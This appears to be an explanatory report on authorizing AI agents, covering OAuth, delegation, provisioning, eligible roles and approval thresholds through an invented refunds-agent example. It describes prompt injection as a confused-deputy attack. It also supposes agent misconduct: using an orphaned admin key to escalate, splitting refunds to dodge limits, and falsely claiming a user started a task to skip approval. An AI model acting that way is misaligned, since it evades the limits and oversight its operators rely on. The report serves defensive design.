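# Re-authorizing AI agents for higher privileges and managing their roles and credentials

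## Agent identities, roles and credentials

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and the surrounding software carries them out, such as querying a database, sending an email or transferring money. Each action reaches another system, which has to check that the action is allowed. Companies mostly handle this as they do for staff and ordinary programs, with an account, a set of permissions attached to it, and a secret or certificate that shows the caller may use it. Re-authorization is for steps that require more authority than those permissions give and more than the agent should hold permanently. Somebody has to decide whether to grant the extra authority, and any authority granted has to be temporary.

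The range of things agents can do this way has grown quickly. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, cites a count of 177,436 agent tools that appeared in public Model Context Protocol repositories between November 2024 and February 2026. The protocol is a common standard for connecting models to outside software. A rising share of those tools take actions instead of only fetching information.

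In this invented example, an online shop uses an agent to handle refunds. Customers write in about broken or missing goods, and the agent has four tools: it can read the support inbox, look up an order, send a reply, and ask a payment service to return money to a customer's card. It may refund up to 50 dollars without approval, but the refunds manager must approve anything larger. The agent usually works through the inbox alone, though Ruth, who works in customer support, sometimes gives it one of her cases.

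### Who is calling, and what may it do

Identification means picking out which agent is calling. The refunds agent has an agent identity, a record by which other systems recognise it, separate from the identities of Ruth, who uses it, and the company that built it. Authentication tests the caller's claim to that identity, using a credential such as a key, certificate or token that an impostor should not have. Authorization determines whether the caller may take a particular action. Surapani and colleagues distinguish authentication from authorization because they fail in different ways. An agent can present a valid token and still lack the authority for its request.

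Developers in a hurry often give an agent a static API key, a long password-like string that a service accepts until somebody cancels it. *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), points out that such a key does not prove identity, since any person or program that obtains it can make the same calls.

Authorization usually starts from a role, a named set of permissions. The shop might define a role called "refunds-basic" that covers reading orders, replying to customers and creating refunds of up to 50 dollars, then assign it to the agent. If the shop later withdraws the role, the agent loses all of those permissions.

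### One refund, step by step

Suppose a lamp arrives broken and the agent settles on a refund of 40 dollars. Many web services would handle the next few seconds with OAuth 2.0, the standard that Hardt (2012) set out in *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework*. OAuth was a response to a bad habit. People were giving their passwords to third-party programs, which then had far more access than they needed, and the only way to shut one program out was to change the password and shut out all of them. Under OAuth the program gets a credential of its own:

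1. The agent's software contacts the authorization server, the system that obtains consent and issues tokens. It authenticates with the agent's own credential and asks for the scope `refunds:create`. A scope is a label for a kind of access.
2. The authorization server checks the credential, finds that the agent's role covers that scope, and issues an access token: a credential, usually short-lived, that a service accepts as proof of permission. This one works for ten minutes.
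3. The agent's software sends the payment service the order number, the amount and the access token.
4. The payment service confirms that the token is genuine, has not expired and includes the right scope. Then it pays the customer.

The token expires after ten minutes. If a person gave the original consent, asking her again every ten minutes would be impractical, so the authorization server may also issue a refresh token, a longer-lived credential used only to obtain new access tokens. In Hardt's design, the program sends the refresh token only to the authorization server, never to the payment service. The new access tokens can have the same scope as before or a narrower one, so a refresh token can extend the duration of an agent's authority but not expand its scope. For the lamp, the agent doesn't need a refresh token because it is using its own identity and can authenticate again.

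None of those four steps includes the 50-dollar limit. The scope `refunds:create` permits a refund of 40 dollars or 4,000. Surapani and colleagues make the same complaint about a scope such as `email.send`, which doesn't specify the recipient or the task. The shop could write the limit into the model's instructions, but then only the model's compliance would prevent a 4,000-dollar refund. Surapani and colleagues advise treating the model's output as an input to the authorization decision, never as the decision itself.

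So the shop puts a gateway between the agent and the payment service. The gateway rejects any payment above 50 dollars that lacks an approval. In the general pattern, one component intercepts requests and another decides whether to allow them according to a central policy. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, an identity standards body, describes this pattern as well established.

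### Whose action the log records

In the lamp example, the agent acted as itself. When Ruth passes along an order and writes "please refund this one", the agent may be using her authority. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, 2020), a standard for trading one token for another, defines two ways to do this. Under delegation, the agent keeps its own identity and acts visibly as Ruth's representative. Under impersonation, the agent receives some or all of Ruth's rights, and the payment service cannot distinguish it from her.

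| How the agent acts | Identities in the token | Entry in the payment service's log |
| --- | --- | --- |
| As itself | The agent | Refunds agent returned 40 dollars |
| Visibly on Ruth's behalf | Ruth and the agent | Refunds agent, acting for Ruth, returned 40 dollars |
| Indistinguishably from Ruth | Ruth | Ruth returned 40 dollars |

A delegation token in the common JSON Web Token format has Ruth's identifier in its `sub` (subject) field and the agent's in its `act` (actor) field.

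The difference matters when an accountant asks a month later about a refund that nobody remembers. If the log contains only Ruth's name, the accountant will question Ruth, who may not know what happened. South reports that services often log an agent's calls exactly as if the user had made them. NIST objects that this destroys the non-repudiation that financial and health systems depend on, meaning the assurance that a person cannot later disown a transaction recorded as hers. If the agent acts as itself, the log entry names no person, so the shop needs a separate record of the agent's sponsor, the named person answerable for it.

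An agent can impersonate a user and still have limited access. Jones and colleagues allow for an impersonation token that is narrow in scope, short-lived, or valid for a single use. In practice, much impersonation is less restricted. NIST describes people giving agents their own passwords, or running agents on a laptop under their own user account, and both arrangements combine impersonation with broad access. The problem is harder with agents that operate a web browser, because South considers it nearly impossible to distinguish their clicks from the user's.

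Delegation looks like the better default wherever systems support it, but support is patchy. Under the token exchange standard, the authorization server may decide whether to issue a token containing both identities. According to the draft proposal *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026), existing specifications offer no consistent way to represent the acting agent across token formats. An accurate log also does not guarantee that an action was proper. Enterprise Security Tech, reporting on government guidance, describes compromised agents with excessive permissions approving payments while appearing legitimate in the records.

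### Least privilege, elevation and escalation

Least privilege means that a person or program should hold only the permissions its task requires. The refunds agent has no reason to change the shop's bank details, so its role does not include that permission. The opposite tendency is to accumulate standing privilege, which is authority an agent holds continuously, whether or not its current task needs it. Some standing privilege is usually unavoidable. For example, the shop lets the agent keep the power to refund 50 dollars because small refunds are its daily work and a mistaken one costs little.

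An engineer can read a fixed program's code and list every call it will make, but nobody can write that list for an agent, because its choice of tools depends on what it finds during the task. Granting an agent broad permissions in advance leaves most of them unused but still dangerous, while granting narrow ones stalls some legitimate work. South concludes that authorizing flexible agents in advance conflicts with least privilege.

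Elevation is an approved, limited increase in an agent's authority. For example, an agent can issue refunds of up to 50 dollars, and a customer returns a coat that cost 180 dollars. The gateway rejects the refund, the refunds manager reviews and approves it, and the gateway then allows that one refund. Afterwards, the agent's limit is 50 dollars again.

If the gateway instead rejected the refund, the agent might look for another route, find a payment administrator's key in an old configuration file, and use it to call the payment service directly. The customer would get the same 180 dollars, but this would be unauthorized escalation, an increase in authority that nobody entitled to grant it has approved. This can happen without an attacker. NIST warns that even an agent with strictly limited authorization may exploit vulnerabilities or find orphaned credentials (live keys that no one manages)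 while completing its task.

The payment service accepts both refunds, and the extra access is the same in each. The refunds differ only in who approved that access and whether that person had the authority to do so. If Ruth clicks "approve" on the coat refund but the shop has never given her authority over large refunds, the escalation is still unauthorized, even though a human approved it.

### The confused deputy

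An agent can also do harm without gaining any authority. For example, a customer with no valid claim might send a message that includes a line worded like a note from the shop's management, telling the agent to pay. If the model treats that line as an instruction, the agent refunds 45 dollars. The agent is genuine, its token is valid, its scope covers refunds, and the amount is under the limit. The customer has used the agent's authority to get a refund they had no power to issue themselves.

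Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem, in which a trusted program is led to use its authority for someone who lacks it. When the misleading input is text that a language model reads, it is usually called prompt injection. Surapani and colleagues argue for treating prompt injection as a way around authorization, while many researchers study it as a weakness of models. Under this approach, a system also has to check where the text behind the request came from and whether that source was entitled to make the agent use its authority, because a system that checks only whether the agent has enough authority will approve the 45-dollar refund every time.

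That second check is awkward for the refunds agent because its job is to read customers' messages, and even honest customers are requesting refunds they cannot authorize. The shop can't ignore the messages, but it can limit how the agent uses them. A message can be a reason to look up an order, while the order records and the shop's refund policy determine whether the customer is owed anything. Least privilege helps here only by limiting the loss to 50 dollars per refund.

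### What is new about agents

Companies have run non-human accounts for decades, such as service accounts for programs that export sales figures each night. NIST argues in its post that the main problems with agents are the familiar ones of shared passwords, long-lived keys and overly broad access, and that existing standards are the place to start. The post draws on talks with companies in the field and public comments on a February 2026 NIST concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, by Booth, Fisher and colleagues. South broadly agrees for the simple case, saying that OAuth works well when an agent uses tools inside one organisation while its user is present, but less well when the agent works across organisations or long after the user has gone.

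At the technical level, a token for an agent can be the same kind of object as a token for a payroll program. The difficulty comes from the agent that uses the token.

A payroll program does the same thing every month, but an agent given a broad goal may try several ways to reach it, including some its owner didn't foresee. If the refunds agent is blocked from refunding 180 dollars, it might issue four refunds of 45 dollars, each within its limit. Permissions that look harmless separately can also be harmful together. For example, an agent that can read orders and send email can send a customer's address to a stranger. An employee could do either of these things too, but the shop can train her, and she knows she could lose her job for splitting a refund to get around a limit. Access controls for staff have always relied on that knowledge.

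Instructions to agents are also vaguer. When Ruth presses a "refund" button, the click clearly records what she wanted. South contrasts this with a user who forwards a long email thread with a line of instruction, leaving the agent to infer both the task and how much authority the user meant to give it. Any of those emails could contain text from an outsider, so forwarding them also exposes the agent to the confused deputy problem.

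Agents also work faster than people, so their mistakes can add up faster. Suppose a support worker processes 10 refunds an hour and the agent processes 600. If both misread the refund policy and pay out 50 dollars each time, the worker loses the shop 500 dollars in an hour and the agent loses it 30,000, possibly overnight, when nobody is watching. A limit on each refund does little to control the total. An agent working unattended may also have nobody to ask when it reaches a step that needs permission, since the person who set the task may be asleep.

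Finally, agents create other agents. The refunds agent might start a sub-agent to examine photographs of damaged goods. According to Surapani and colleagues, the sub-agent tends to receive only a partial account of the task, and sometimes a credential that identifies the software it runs on but not the person it is working for. It may also receive more access than it needs. The sub-agent has no use for `refunds:create`, but it will have that scope if the refunds agent passes along its own token.

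## Registering an agent and assigning its first role

The shop can notice that the refunds agent has given a sub-agent too much access only if someone recorded what access each agent was supposed to have. Provisioning means creating that record, together with the agent's identity, role and first credential, before the agent starts work. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) proposes a governance scheme for machine identities that would require a documented business reason, a named human owner, a statement of the minimum access and a security review before any agent goes live. Software accounts often get much less attention. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes accounts that are not covered by the process for employees joining and leaving, and that have standing permissions nobody reviews.

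### The provisioning record

The shop makes eight entries for the refunds agent, in this order. The details are illustrative.

| Step | Entry for the refunds agent | What the shop uses it for later |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Inventory entry | "Support-RefundsBot", with its model and four tools | Finding every affected agent when a model or tool turns out to be faulty |
| 2. Sponsor | The refunds manager | Knowing whom to call in an incident, and who decides whether the agent still needs its access |
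| 3. Purpose | Refunds for broken or missing goods | Judging whether a request for more access fits the job |
| 4. Environment | The live shop, separate from the test copy | Keeping test agents away from real payments |
| 5. Identity | Its own | Telling its actions apart in logs, and disabling it alone |
| 6. Role | refunds-basic | Comparing the access it has with the access it uses |
| 7. First credential | A short-lived certificate | Proving its identity when it asks for access tokens |
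| 8. Planned end date | 30 June 2027 | Ending its access if nobody renews it |

An agent's inventory entry needs more detail than an ordinary program's. Surapani and colleagues would also record where the agent stores its memory, which sources it reads, whether it may create sub-agents, and when a human must approve its actions. They want this detail because an agent's powers can grow without anyone releasing new code. An agent that the shop approved to read a calendar might later gain a payment tool, and they recommend a new approval whenever that happens. The shop can detect such a change only if it has recorded the agent's original tools.

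Microsoft advises naming a technical owner as well as a sponsor. The refunds manager can judge whether the shop still needs the agent, but she probably can't repair its certificate. Microsoft also suggests a handover check when an agent moves into production, in which an identity administrator confirms its sponsor, permissions and applicable policies.

Surapani and colleagues warn that heavy governance pushes people to create agents in secret, using shared keys or their own accounts, and those agents never reach the inventory. If registering an agent takes three weeks, some people will borrow Ruth's password instead. The eight entries should fit on a short form, and only agents that can move money or change records should need the slower security review.

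### Whose identity the agent uses

The fastest way to get an agent running is to let it work inside a user's session. In *Identity and Access Management for AI Agents*, a 2026 workshop paper, Kalyanasundaram objects that such an agent gets all of the user's permissions, however narrow its task, and that nobody can give it less access than the user has. The agent is again impersonating the user, so only the user's name appears in the log. If the refunds agent worked in Ruth's session, it could read her staff messages, and it might stop working when she signed out.

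A shared service account at least separates the agent from Ruth. But Kalyanasundaram points out that companies built service accounts for stable connections between programs, often with a fixed secret, no expiry date and no responsible person. If the agent shares the account with the shop's stock-counting program, the shop also can't tell from the log which of the two issued a refund, and it can't disable one without stopping the other.

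With a separate agent identity, the shop can give the refunds agent less access than any employee has and switch it off without affecting anyone else. A separate identity is the best default for an agent that can move money, though it takes more administration and existing systems don't always support it well. For example, Microsoft notes that one of its activity logs records agent identities as ordinary applications, so an investigator has to match the entries against sign-in records to identify the ones from agents.

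A test by Okta, which sells identity software, shows what can go wrong when an agent has no identity of its own. In Okta's *An AI agent is not a service app* (2026), an assistant agent connected to a finance system with three permissions: reading your own pay, reading everyone's pay, and changing pay. Charlie, an engineer, had only the first. Alice, who plans compensation, had the first two, and Bob, the finance chief, had all three. The agent made three requests for each user, asking for more access each time. Okta ran the requests once with the agent registered as a service app, an ordinary application account that trades the user's token for a new one, and once with it registered under its own identity.

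The system granted every request from the service app. Charlie was entitled to see only his own salary, but his agent received one token for reading the whole salary ledger, including the chief executive's pay, and another that also let it change anyone's pay. Alice's agent received permission to change salaries too. When the agent had its own identity, the system refused those three requests and granted the other six.

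The service app's token included Charlie's name, but the authorization server checked only whether the app had the requested permissions, not whether Charlie did. Because the app needs all three permissions to serve Bob, it could obtain all three for anyone. In the other arrangement, the agent presented a signed statement that named both itself and Charlie. The finance system's authorization server compared the request with Charlie's own permissions and refused it.

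Okta sells the remedy, helped write the protocol behind it, and chose how to configure both sides of the comparison. Its evidence is the tokens and error messages, which show what the agent could have done with the salary data. The test does not show that token exchange is unsafe in itself. Red Hat's *Wiring zero trust identity for AI agents* (2026) describes a demonstration that uses the same exchange standard with a policy engine, which allows an agent to do only what both the user and the agent's own policy permit. A service app with that check would also have refused Charlie's request, although its token still wouldn't have identified the agent.

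The shop therefore needs a separate identity for the agent and a check on the user's permissions. Suppose a trainee may refund at most 20 dollars. When the agent acts for her, its limit should also be 20 dollars, even though it can refund 50 when it acts under its own identity.

### Getting the first credential

A new agent needs a credential to authenticate before it can get an access token. The shop could keep that credential in a secure vault, but then the agent would need another credential to open the vault. Engineers call this the bootstrap problem, or the problem of "secret zero". *Solving the Bottom Turtle* (Feldman, Fox and colleagues, 2020) compares it to the old story in which the world rests on a turtle, which rests on another turtle, and so on.

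Feldman and colleagues propose relying on something that can already identify which program is running, such as the hardware or the cloud provider, so that the program can receive an identity without presenting any secret. They reject the two obvious alternatives. An engineer can install a secret by hand each time, but that becomes impractical when software starts and stops many copies of a program automatically. A developer can instead write the secret into the code, but such secrets often end up in public repositories.

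SPIFFE, the Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone, is an open standard for identities of this kind, and SPIRE is software that issues them. SPIRE checks a program's surroundings before giving it an identity, a process known as workload attestation. SPIFFE's *SPIRE Concepts* describes the sequence, which would go like this for the refunds agent:

1. An administrator registers the agent with the SPIRE server under a name such as `spiffe://shop.example/refunds-agent`. She also lists the properties a program must have to receive that name, such as the system account it runs under.
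2. A helper program on the agent's machine proves to the server which machine it is on. On a rented cloud machine, it can submit an identity document from the cloud provider, and the server asks the provider to confirm it. (SPIRE's documentation calls this helper an "agent", but it has nothing to do with AI.)
3. The refunds agent starts and asks the helper for its identity, without giving a password.
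4. The helper asks the operating system which process made the request, and looks up that process's properties.
5. If the properties match the registration, the helper gives the refunds agent a short-lived certificate with its name on it.

The agent can use the certificate to prove its identity to other services, but the certificate doesn't authorize it to issue refunds. *Federating Trust Perimeters* (2026) notes that SPIFFE handles only authentication, which is an advantage for a first credential. Surapani and colleagues recommend keeping an agent's initial identity separate from its authority to act, which a system should issue only after checking the user, the policy and the requested action. Without this separation, the first credential would be enough to authorize anything the agent can do.

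In Red Hat's demonstration, a newly deployed agent called "summarizer-everything" has no access until someone writes a policy for it. An administrator can later narrow an agent's access by editing one rule, without redeploying the agent or replacing its certificate.

If a thief copied the refunds agent's certificate and private key, the payment service wouldn't pay out on the certificate alone. The theft would still be serious, because the thief could request a token from the authorization server in the agent's name. But the shop could block that request at the server, and the gateway would still enforce the 50-dollar limit.

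Attestation checks the software around the model. According to *AI Identity* (2026), a survey of the field, no current mechanism checks the model itself, its instructions or what it is about to do. If someone rewrote the refunds agent's instructions in a separate settings file, SPIRE could still issue the same certificate. The method also depends on controlling the machines, which South identifies as a problem for agents that work across organisations. For example, a supplier cannot inspect the shop's servers.

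SPIRE also takes work to run. *AIP* (2026), which proposes a rival identity protocol for agents, lists Uber, Stripe and Netflix among the companies that use SPIFFE in production, but notes that SPIRE needs its own servers and certificate authorities. A small company might do better with an identity that its cloud provider manages. Microsoft recommends that option for production agents on its platform because the customer has no credential to maintain.

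The link between SPIFFE and OAuth is also unfinished. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) reports that the method for authenticating to an OAuth server with a SPIFFE identity is still a draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes internet standards. A broader draft on agents, *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo et al., 2026), has reached the stage of adoption by an IETF working group. Even so, *AI Identity* reports that the payments company Block runs SPIFFE and OAuth together in production.

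### The objects behind a Microsoft Entra Agent ID

Entra is Microsoft's directory service, where a company keeps its accounts and permissions. It splits an agent's provisioning record across several linked objects and keeps the credential on a different object from the one that represents the agent.

Registration starts with an agent identity blueprint, a template for one kind of agent. If the shop wanted separate refunds agents for Britain and France, it could create both from a "Refunds agent" blueprint. Each organisation's directory, which Microsoft calls a tenant, contains a local representation of the blueprint called a blueprint principal. Microsoft's audit logs record the creation of new agents under that principal. Each agent has its own account, called an agent identity, with its own permissions and sponsor. An agent can also have a user account if it needs something that only users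 get, such as a mailbox.

Microsoft says that agent identities have no credentials of their own. To act as either the British or the French refunds agent, the software authenticates with the same blueprint credential, specifies which agent identity it wants, and exchanges the result for a token in that agent's name.

This makes the blueprint's credential far more valuable than a token for one agent. A stolen token gives a thief one agent's permissions until it expires. Datadog Security Labs' *Entra Agent ID* (2026) explains that anyone who can add a credential to a blueprint can act as every agent created from it. A blueprint can have up to 250 agent identities in each tenant. A software vendor's blueprint may be in use in many customers' tenants at once, and those customers depend on the vendor to protect it.

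Administrators can also mark some permissions as inheritable. Granting one of these to the blueprint principal gives it to all of that blueprint's agents in the tenant. Datadog Security Labs found that inherited permissions don't appear on the individual agent identities, so a reviewer who looked only at the French agent's account could miss some of its access.

The arrangement also has advantages, because there are fewer credentials to protect, an attacker can't quietly attach a new one to a single agent, and disabling the blueprint stops all its agents from authenticating. Microsoft recommends separate blueprints for test and live environments. The shop should also keep agents that handle money on a different blueprint from agents that write product descriptions, and grant refund permissions to individual agents. The right to administer agents needs protection too. In April 2026, the security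 firm Silverfort reported in *Agent ID Administrator scope overreach* that people with Microsoft's role for this job could take over unrelated accounts. Microsoft has patched the flaw, according to Expert Insights' *Microsoft Entra ID’s New AI Agent Roles Could Be Abused* (2026).

### Creating the agent's accounts in other services

The shop's order system and helpdesk may each keep their own list of accounts. Companies already use SCIM to create, update and remove employees' accounts in outside services from one central directory. A June 2026 draft by Wahl, Zollner and colleagues, *AI Agent Resource Extension for the System for Cross-domain Identity Management (SCIM)*, would do the same for agents. Each service would receive the agent's display name, a unique username and a flag for whether it is active, plus a description and a list of owners if the shop supplies them. The shop could also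 add the agent to a group, such as one for the refunds-basic role.

The shop can therefore use SCIM to register the agent with the helpdesk and assign it to a group, but the helpdesk determines what members of that group may do. The helpdesk also determines what "inactive" means, so the shop should test that marking the agent inactive blocks it.

*SCIM Agent Governance Extension* (Kushwaha, 2026) proposes adding start and end dates for each agent. Outside those dates, a service should treat the agent as suspended and issue it no new tokens, so the shop's planned end date would take effect without anyone having to remember it. The proposal also includes a state for agents that have an account but can't yet authenticate, which would suit the period before the handover check. It leaves out permissions for individual tools because they belong in the systems that make authorization decisions,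 so the 50-dollar limit would stay in the shop's gateway.

Both proposals are individual drafts and may change or disappear. The one by Wahl and colleagues expires on 7 December 2026 unless they renew it. An earlier attempt, Abbey and Cohen's *SCIM Agents and Agentic Applications Extension* (2025), expired in April 2026.

### Standing roles and eligible roles

An agent can use a standing role at any time, but an eligible role gives it no access until the agent activates it for a task that requires it. Activation might last an hour or cover a single action. Eligible roles are a form of just-in-time access, which Surapani and colleagues favour for agents. Kalyanasundaram gives the example of an agent that can write to financial records only while a company closes its monthly accounts.

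Suppose the refunds agent issues three large refunds a day and each takes one minute. With a standing role, anyone who took over the agent could issue large refunds during all 1,440 minutes of the day. An eligible role would reduce that to the three minutes when the role is active.

The eligible role offers less protection than that comparison suggests if the agent can activate it unaided. A customer's message that tricks the agent into paying 400 dollars could also trick it into activating the role first. To prevent this, the decision to activate the role has to come from outside the model, either from a person or from a rule that checks reliable data such as the order records. Automatic activation still leaves a record and limits what a thief can do with a stolen token.

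Eligible roles also slow work down, and everything that depends on them stops if the activation system fails. For the refunds agent, it makes sense to keep routine work in a standing role and large refunds in an eligible one. The figures in its permission table are illustrative:

| Action | Access | Limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Read messages | Standing | Support inbox only |
| Look up orders | Standing | Orders from the customer in the current case, without card details |
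| Send a reply | Standing | To that customer only |
| Start a sub-agent to examine photographs | Standing | The sub-agent can read that case's photographs and nothing else |
| Refund up to 50 dollars | Standing | 50 dollars in total per order, and 1,000 dollars a day overall |
| Refund more than 50 dollars | Eligible | One refund, after the refunds manager approves it |
| Change bank details or any agent's role | None | Staff only |

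The limit per order prevents split refunds, and the daily limit caps the damage from a repeated mistake. Surapani and colleagues identify the lack of limits on combined actions as among the main gaps in existing systems, so the shop will probably have to build these running totals into its own gateway.

### Least privilege for unpredictable tasks

To write the table, the shop went through the tools one at a time, asked what the most harmful use of each would be, and limited the amounts, records and recipients accordingly. It didn't need a list of every call the agent will make. The agent can still look up orders and send replies in any sequence. Since both actions cover only the customer in the current case, no sequence should send one customer's address to another.

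Surapani and colleagues call a set of limits like this an authorization envelope, which is a structured record of the operations, objects, recipients, time and further delegation that a task allows. Turning a vague request such as "please sort this out" into an envelope is difficult because no widely adopted format expresses an approved purpose in terms that other services can enforce. The shop shouldn't let the model choose its own limits. Instead, ordinary software can take the customer and order number from the helpdesk case when Ruth assigns it, and finalize the envelope before the model reads any messages.

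A trial helps find limits that are too tight or too loose. Microsoft recommends testing agents outside the live environment and running new access policies in report-only mode, which logs what a policy would have blocked without blocking it. The shop could replay old cases and compare the agent's calls with what its role allows. If the agent never opens orders more than a year old, the shop could consider removing that access.

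A short trial can miss legitimate work, though. A trial in November, for example, would include few returns of Christmas presents. If a permission is rarely needed but plausibly useful, the shop can make it eligible instead of deleting it.

After launch, some of the agent's requests will be refused because its role is too narrow, and others because it has misunderstood its task or somebody has misled it. The sponsor can decide whether to change the role by comparing the refused action with the purpose in the provisioning record. If software widened the role automatically after repeated refusals, the agent, or a customer who had misled it, could gain permissions just by asking often enough.

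## Choosing which actions need fresh approval, and from whom

The shop's permission table allows the agent's routine actions, denies some others and requires the refunds manager's approval for large refunds. Engineers call this last kind of check step-up authorization, which means requiring further permission before a more sensitive action can run. The conditions that require the check, such as a large amount, are called triggers.

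The gateway has to check whether each call needs fresh approval when the agent makes it. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), co-written with five partner agencies, describes a scenario in which a support agent's system checks permissions at start-up and then reuses the results. An attacker who takes over a scheduling add-on can use account functions that should need a new check each time, and then reach the agents that handle billing and refunds. According to the news site CyberScoop, the guidance also says the system's designers, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval.

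### Tests for allow, deny or ask

| Test | What makes an action riskier | At the shop |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reversibility | Nobody can easily undo it | Money returned to a card is hard to recover |
| Amount | A mistake costs more | A refund of 180 dollars instead of 40 |
| Data sensitivity | It reads or sends private information | Opening a customer's card details |
| New recipient | Money or data goes somewhere for the first time | Refunding a card that didn't pay for the order |
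| Administrative effect | It changes permissions, limits or logging | Raising the agent's own refund limit |
| Origin | No person started the task | The agent reopens an old case by itself |

Agent Step-Up (ASU), an experimental gateway that Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) built for their study *Approve What, Exactly?*, can require fresh approval because of an action's reversibility, amount or origin, or because the recipient is new. The coding agent Claude Code relies heavily on reversibility. In its automatic mode, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes, read-only tools run freely, and so do edits inside the project folder, because programmers can inspect and undo them. Shell commands, web requests and changes elsewhere on the machine go to a reviewer unless the user has set a narrow rule allowing them.

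Reading can still do harm, because nobody can make a leaked document private again. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Of those surveyed, 98.1 percent were more willing to grant read-only access than other access, but 61.7 percent would never let an agent see sensitive data. The shop therefore needs a separate test for data.

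The gateway can allow an action that raises no concern under any test, and should usually ask for approval otherwise. Denial is better for actions that the agent's job never requires, because a tired or misled person can still approve a request. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had people supervise a simulated assistant that sometimes went beyond its task. Some participants wrote rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action. Their "never" rules blocked all 31 of the excessive actions they covered. Their "ask" rules sent 199 such actions back to the participants, who approved 133.

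The shop can sort its four tools by hand. A company with hundreds might want a language model to do it, but when Yan had a model label tools from their descriptions and simulated "never" rules on those labels, the rules failed to stop 14 percent of the tools they should have blocked. ASU's gateway has a sensible default for unfamiliar tools, which is to ask for approval every time if nobody has declared what inputs the tool takes.

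### Why the agent can't vouch for who started a task

A refund that Ruth requested a minute ago seems safer than one the agent began by itself, but the gateway needs reliable evidence of her request. A "requested by user" field that the agent's software fills in is not reliable, because an agent that a customer has misled can fill it in the same way.

Kodathala and colleagues tested this with an agent under an attacker's control. The agent falsely claimed that a user had asked it to write to its memory, and the policy allowed the write without approval. This happened under every approval design they compared, because the false claim prevented the approval request from appearing. ASU's approval screen therefore labels the origin as unverified, and its designers don't count that trigger as a defence.

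The same confusion can arise without an attacker. Anthropic points out that a sub-agent receives its parent agent's instructions where a user's message would normally go, so every task looks to the sub-agent as if a person had authorized it. Claude Code therefore reviews the task at the handover, when it can still be compared with the original user's words.

The shop's gateway can check the helpdesk instead, which keeps a record of Ruth assigning the case that the agent can't edit. That record shows that she assigned the case, but not that she wanted a 400-dollar refund. It is safest to use a request's origin only to add approvals. The gateway asks for approval if it finds no record of a person, and it still applies the other five tests if it finds one.

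### Thresholds and split refunds

Suppose the agent handles 40 refunds on an ordinary day: 25 of $20 or less, 12 between $20 and $50, and three above $50. These figures and the averages below are illustrative.

| Approval threshold | Requests per day | Manager's time at two minutes each | Largest refund without approval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 dollars | 3 | 6 minutes | 50 dollars |
| 20 dollars | 15 | 30 minutes | 20 dollars |

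If the three large refunds average 150 dollars, the manager checks 450 dollars in six minutes. The lower threshold adds 12 requests averaging 35 dollars, so she spends another 24 minutes checking 420 dollars. This adds some protection, but each extra dollar checked takes about four times as much of her time.

An agent can get around either threshold by dividing a payment into smaller ones, which Kodathala and colleagues call threshold splitting. With a threshold of 50 dollars, ten refunds of 40 dollars pay out 400 dollars without an approval request. Lowering the threshold to 20 dollars only means the agent needs 20 refunds.

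The remedy is a cumulative limit. By default, ASU asks again once a user's actions exceed five effects or 200 dollars within 600 seconds, where an effect is anything other than reading. Here is what happens to the split refund:

1. The first five refunds go through, bringing the count to five and the total to exactly 200 dollars.
2. The sixth would make the count six and the total 240 dollars. It exceeds both limits, so the gateway holds it and asks.
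3. If the manager refuses, the shop has lost 200 dollars instead of 400.

In Kodathala and colleagues' trials, splitting succeeded every time without this limit and never with it. The shop would need to adjust the default, however, because replies to customers also count as effects. An honest agent that sends a refund and a reply to each of three customers within ten minutes would reach six effects and trigger a request, so the shop should count payments separately.

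An attacker could also pay out 200 dollars, wait ten minutes and start again. The shop's existing limit of 1,000 dollars a day would stop this after 25 refunds of 40 dollars. If all the refunds were for the same order, the limit of 50 dollars per order would block the second refund.

European payment rules close the waiting loophole differently. Under *Exemptions from Strong Customer Authentication*, a payment provider may skip the stronger identity check for remote payments of up to 30 euros. The exemption lasts only while payments since the last check total no more than 100 euros, or number no more than five. Only passing a check resets the count, so waiting does not help. If the shop copied this rule and asked for approval after every 200 dollars of unapproved refunds, its 720 dollars of small refunds a day would lead to about three more requests a day.

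The running totals have to cover all of the agent's sessions. Kodathala and colleagues tested sample software for Google's Agent Payments Protocol and found that it counts earlier payments against the budget only if the developer stores past spending and supplies it each time. Otherwise, two payments that each fit within the budget both go through, even if together they exceed it.

### How carefully people answer requests

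South warned in 2025 that users would face thousands of authorization requests and begin approving them by reflex. Coding agents provide the best evidence because they request permission so often. Claude Code users approve 97 percent of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic had earlier reported 93 percent.

A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, since most requests are for harmless commands. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, replacing one request in each session with a request to run a plainly dangerous command. Only 13.6 percent refused it, and the refusal rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users, and Anthropic was making the case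 for a product that replaces human approval. But low stakes alone don't easily explain the fall within sessions, because the stakes were just as low at the start.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers, 64 percent of whom said they often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61 percent said the same. The share varied by action, from 21 percent for reading secrets and other sensitive files to 36 percent for using the internet or connected tools.

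Awareness training may not do much to make developers review agents' requests more closely. Among developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70 percent often approved something without close review, compared with 43 percent of the others. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how much and how long people had used agents, though the survey can't show what causes the gap.

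Some people turn approval requests off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that inadequate human review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent's actions through automatically. In 31, the request gave too little information to judge, for example by showing a command without its effect on the files.

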